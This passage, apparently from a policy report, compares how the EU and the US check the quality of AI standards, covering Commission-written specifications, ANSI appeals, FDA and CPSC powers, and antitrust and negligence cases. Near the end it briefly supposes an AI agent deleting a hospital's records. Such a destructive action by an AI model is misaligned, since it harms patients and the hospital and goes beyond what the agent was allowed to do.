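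A process led by the Commission needn't be slower than JTC 21, even though public deliberation takes time. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market, so speed matters. CEN and CENELEC's first harmonised AI standard took about 41 months from the original request to citation, while independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI in about ten. The comparison is imperfect because the code is less detailed than a standard.

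The Commission may also lack the skills to write tests. Its officials could review the drafts, but noticing that a test is vague is much easier than writing one that two laboratories can repeat. The Commission would need to hire engineers and let developers try out its tests. Developers would still lobby, as they did over the code of practice. The Commission might give way for political reasons that wouldn't sway a technical committee, although people could at least compare the public drafts.

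*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, raises further problems. European specifications could be incompatible with international standards, so a Korean company might have to test the same hiring system twice. If the Commission used an ISO text to avoid this, it might need the copyright holder's permission to reproduce it. The agency also warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a file format but more reasonable for a rule on discrimination, where European law may require more than an international committee could agree on.

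The consumer organisation BEUC would go further. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it recommends that EU legislation not rely on standards at all to define ethical values or fundamental rights. This would keep the hardest choices with elected lawmakers, who may find them as difficult as the engineers do. If Parliament required only that a system be "fair", someone would still have to decide what to measure.

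### Checks on voluntary standards in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Commission's review of AI standards. A private group can publish a weak standard without any agency's approval. The checks come from the standards bodies' own rules, a few specialised regulators, and the courts.

A standards body accredited by ANSI must allow appeals from people who are directly and materially affected by its decisions. They can then take the case to ANSI. ANSI considers whether the body followed its procedures, not whether a test is good enough, so an objector with a strong technical argument can still lose. This route doesn't exist for a company's internal standard or for one written by a private club that ANSI hasn't accredited.

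Some agencies can reject a weak standard in their own field. The Food and Drug Administration decides which standards medical device manufacturers may use to support an application, and can recognise only part of a standard. This could matter for AI that reads X-rays. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally has to rely on a voluntary standard, but can write a binding rule if the standard doesn't adequately reduce the risk or too few companies follow it. It did so in 2022 for cords on custom window blinds, which can strangle children. A federal appeals court struck down the rule a year later, partly because the agency hadn't let people comment on the injury data behind it. No agency has a comparable general power over AI models.

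Competition law can punish companies that take over a vote. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the change. They won by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel-pipe makers had got around its rules but hadn't broken them. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the largest maker of steel pipes, *Allied Tube*.

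Standards bodies can be liable too. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's name to cast doubt on a rival's safety device. These cases give standards bodies a financial reason to manage conflicts of interest, though that reason may be weaker for JTC 21. A small AI developer could bring a similar case if its larger rivals wrote a test to exclude it. A tenant rejected by a badly tested system probably couldn't, because competition law protects markets and the tenant isn't a competitor.

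The tenant may have a claim under discrimination or negligence law instead. In negligence cases, US courts generally treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the two tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find an AI developer careless even if it met every clause of a standard its own employees wrote.

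This gives developers a real incentive to write better standards, but it works only after someone has suffered harm, found out that an AI system caused it, and paid for a lawyer. The threat also depends on developers expecting to get caught. It is probably strongest for a visible accident, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, and weakest for thousands of small unfair decisions that nobody notices.
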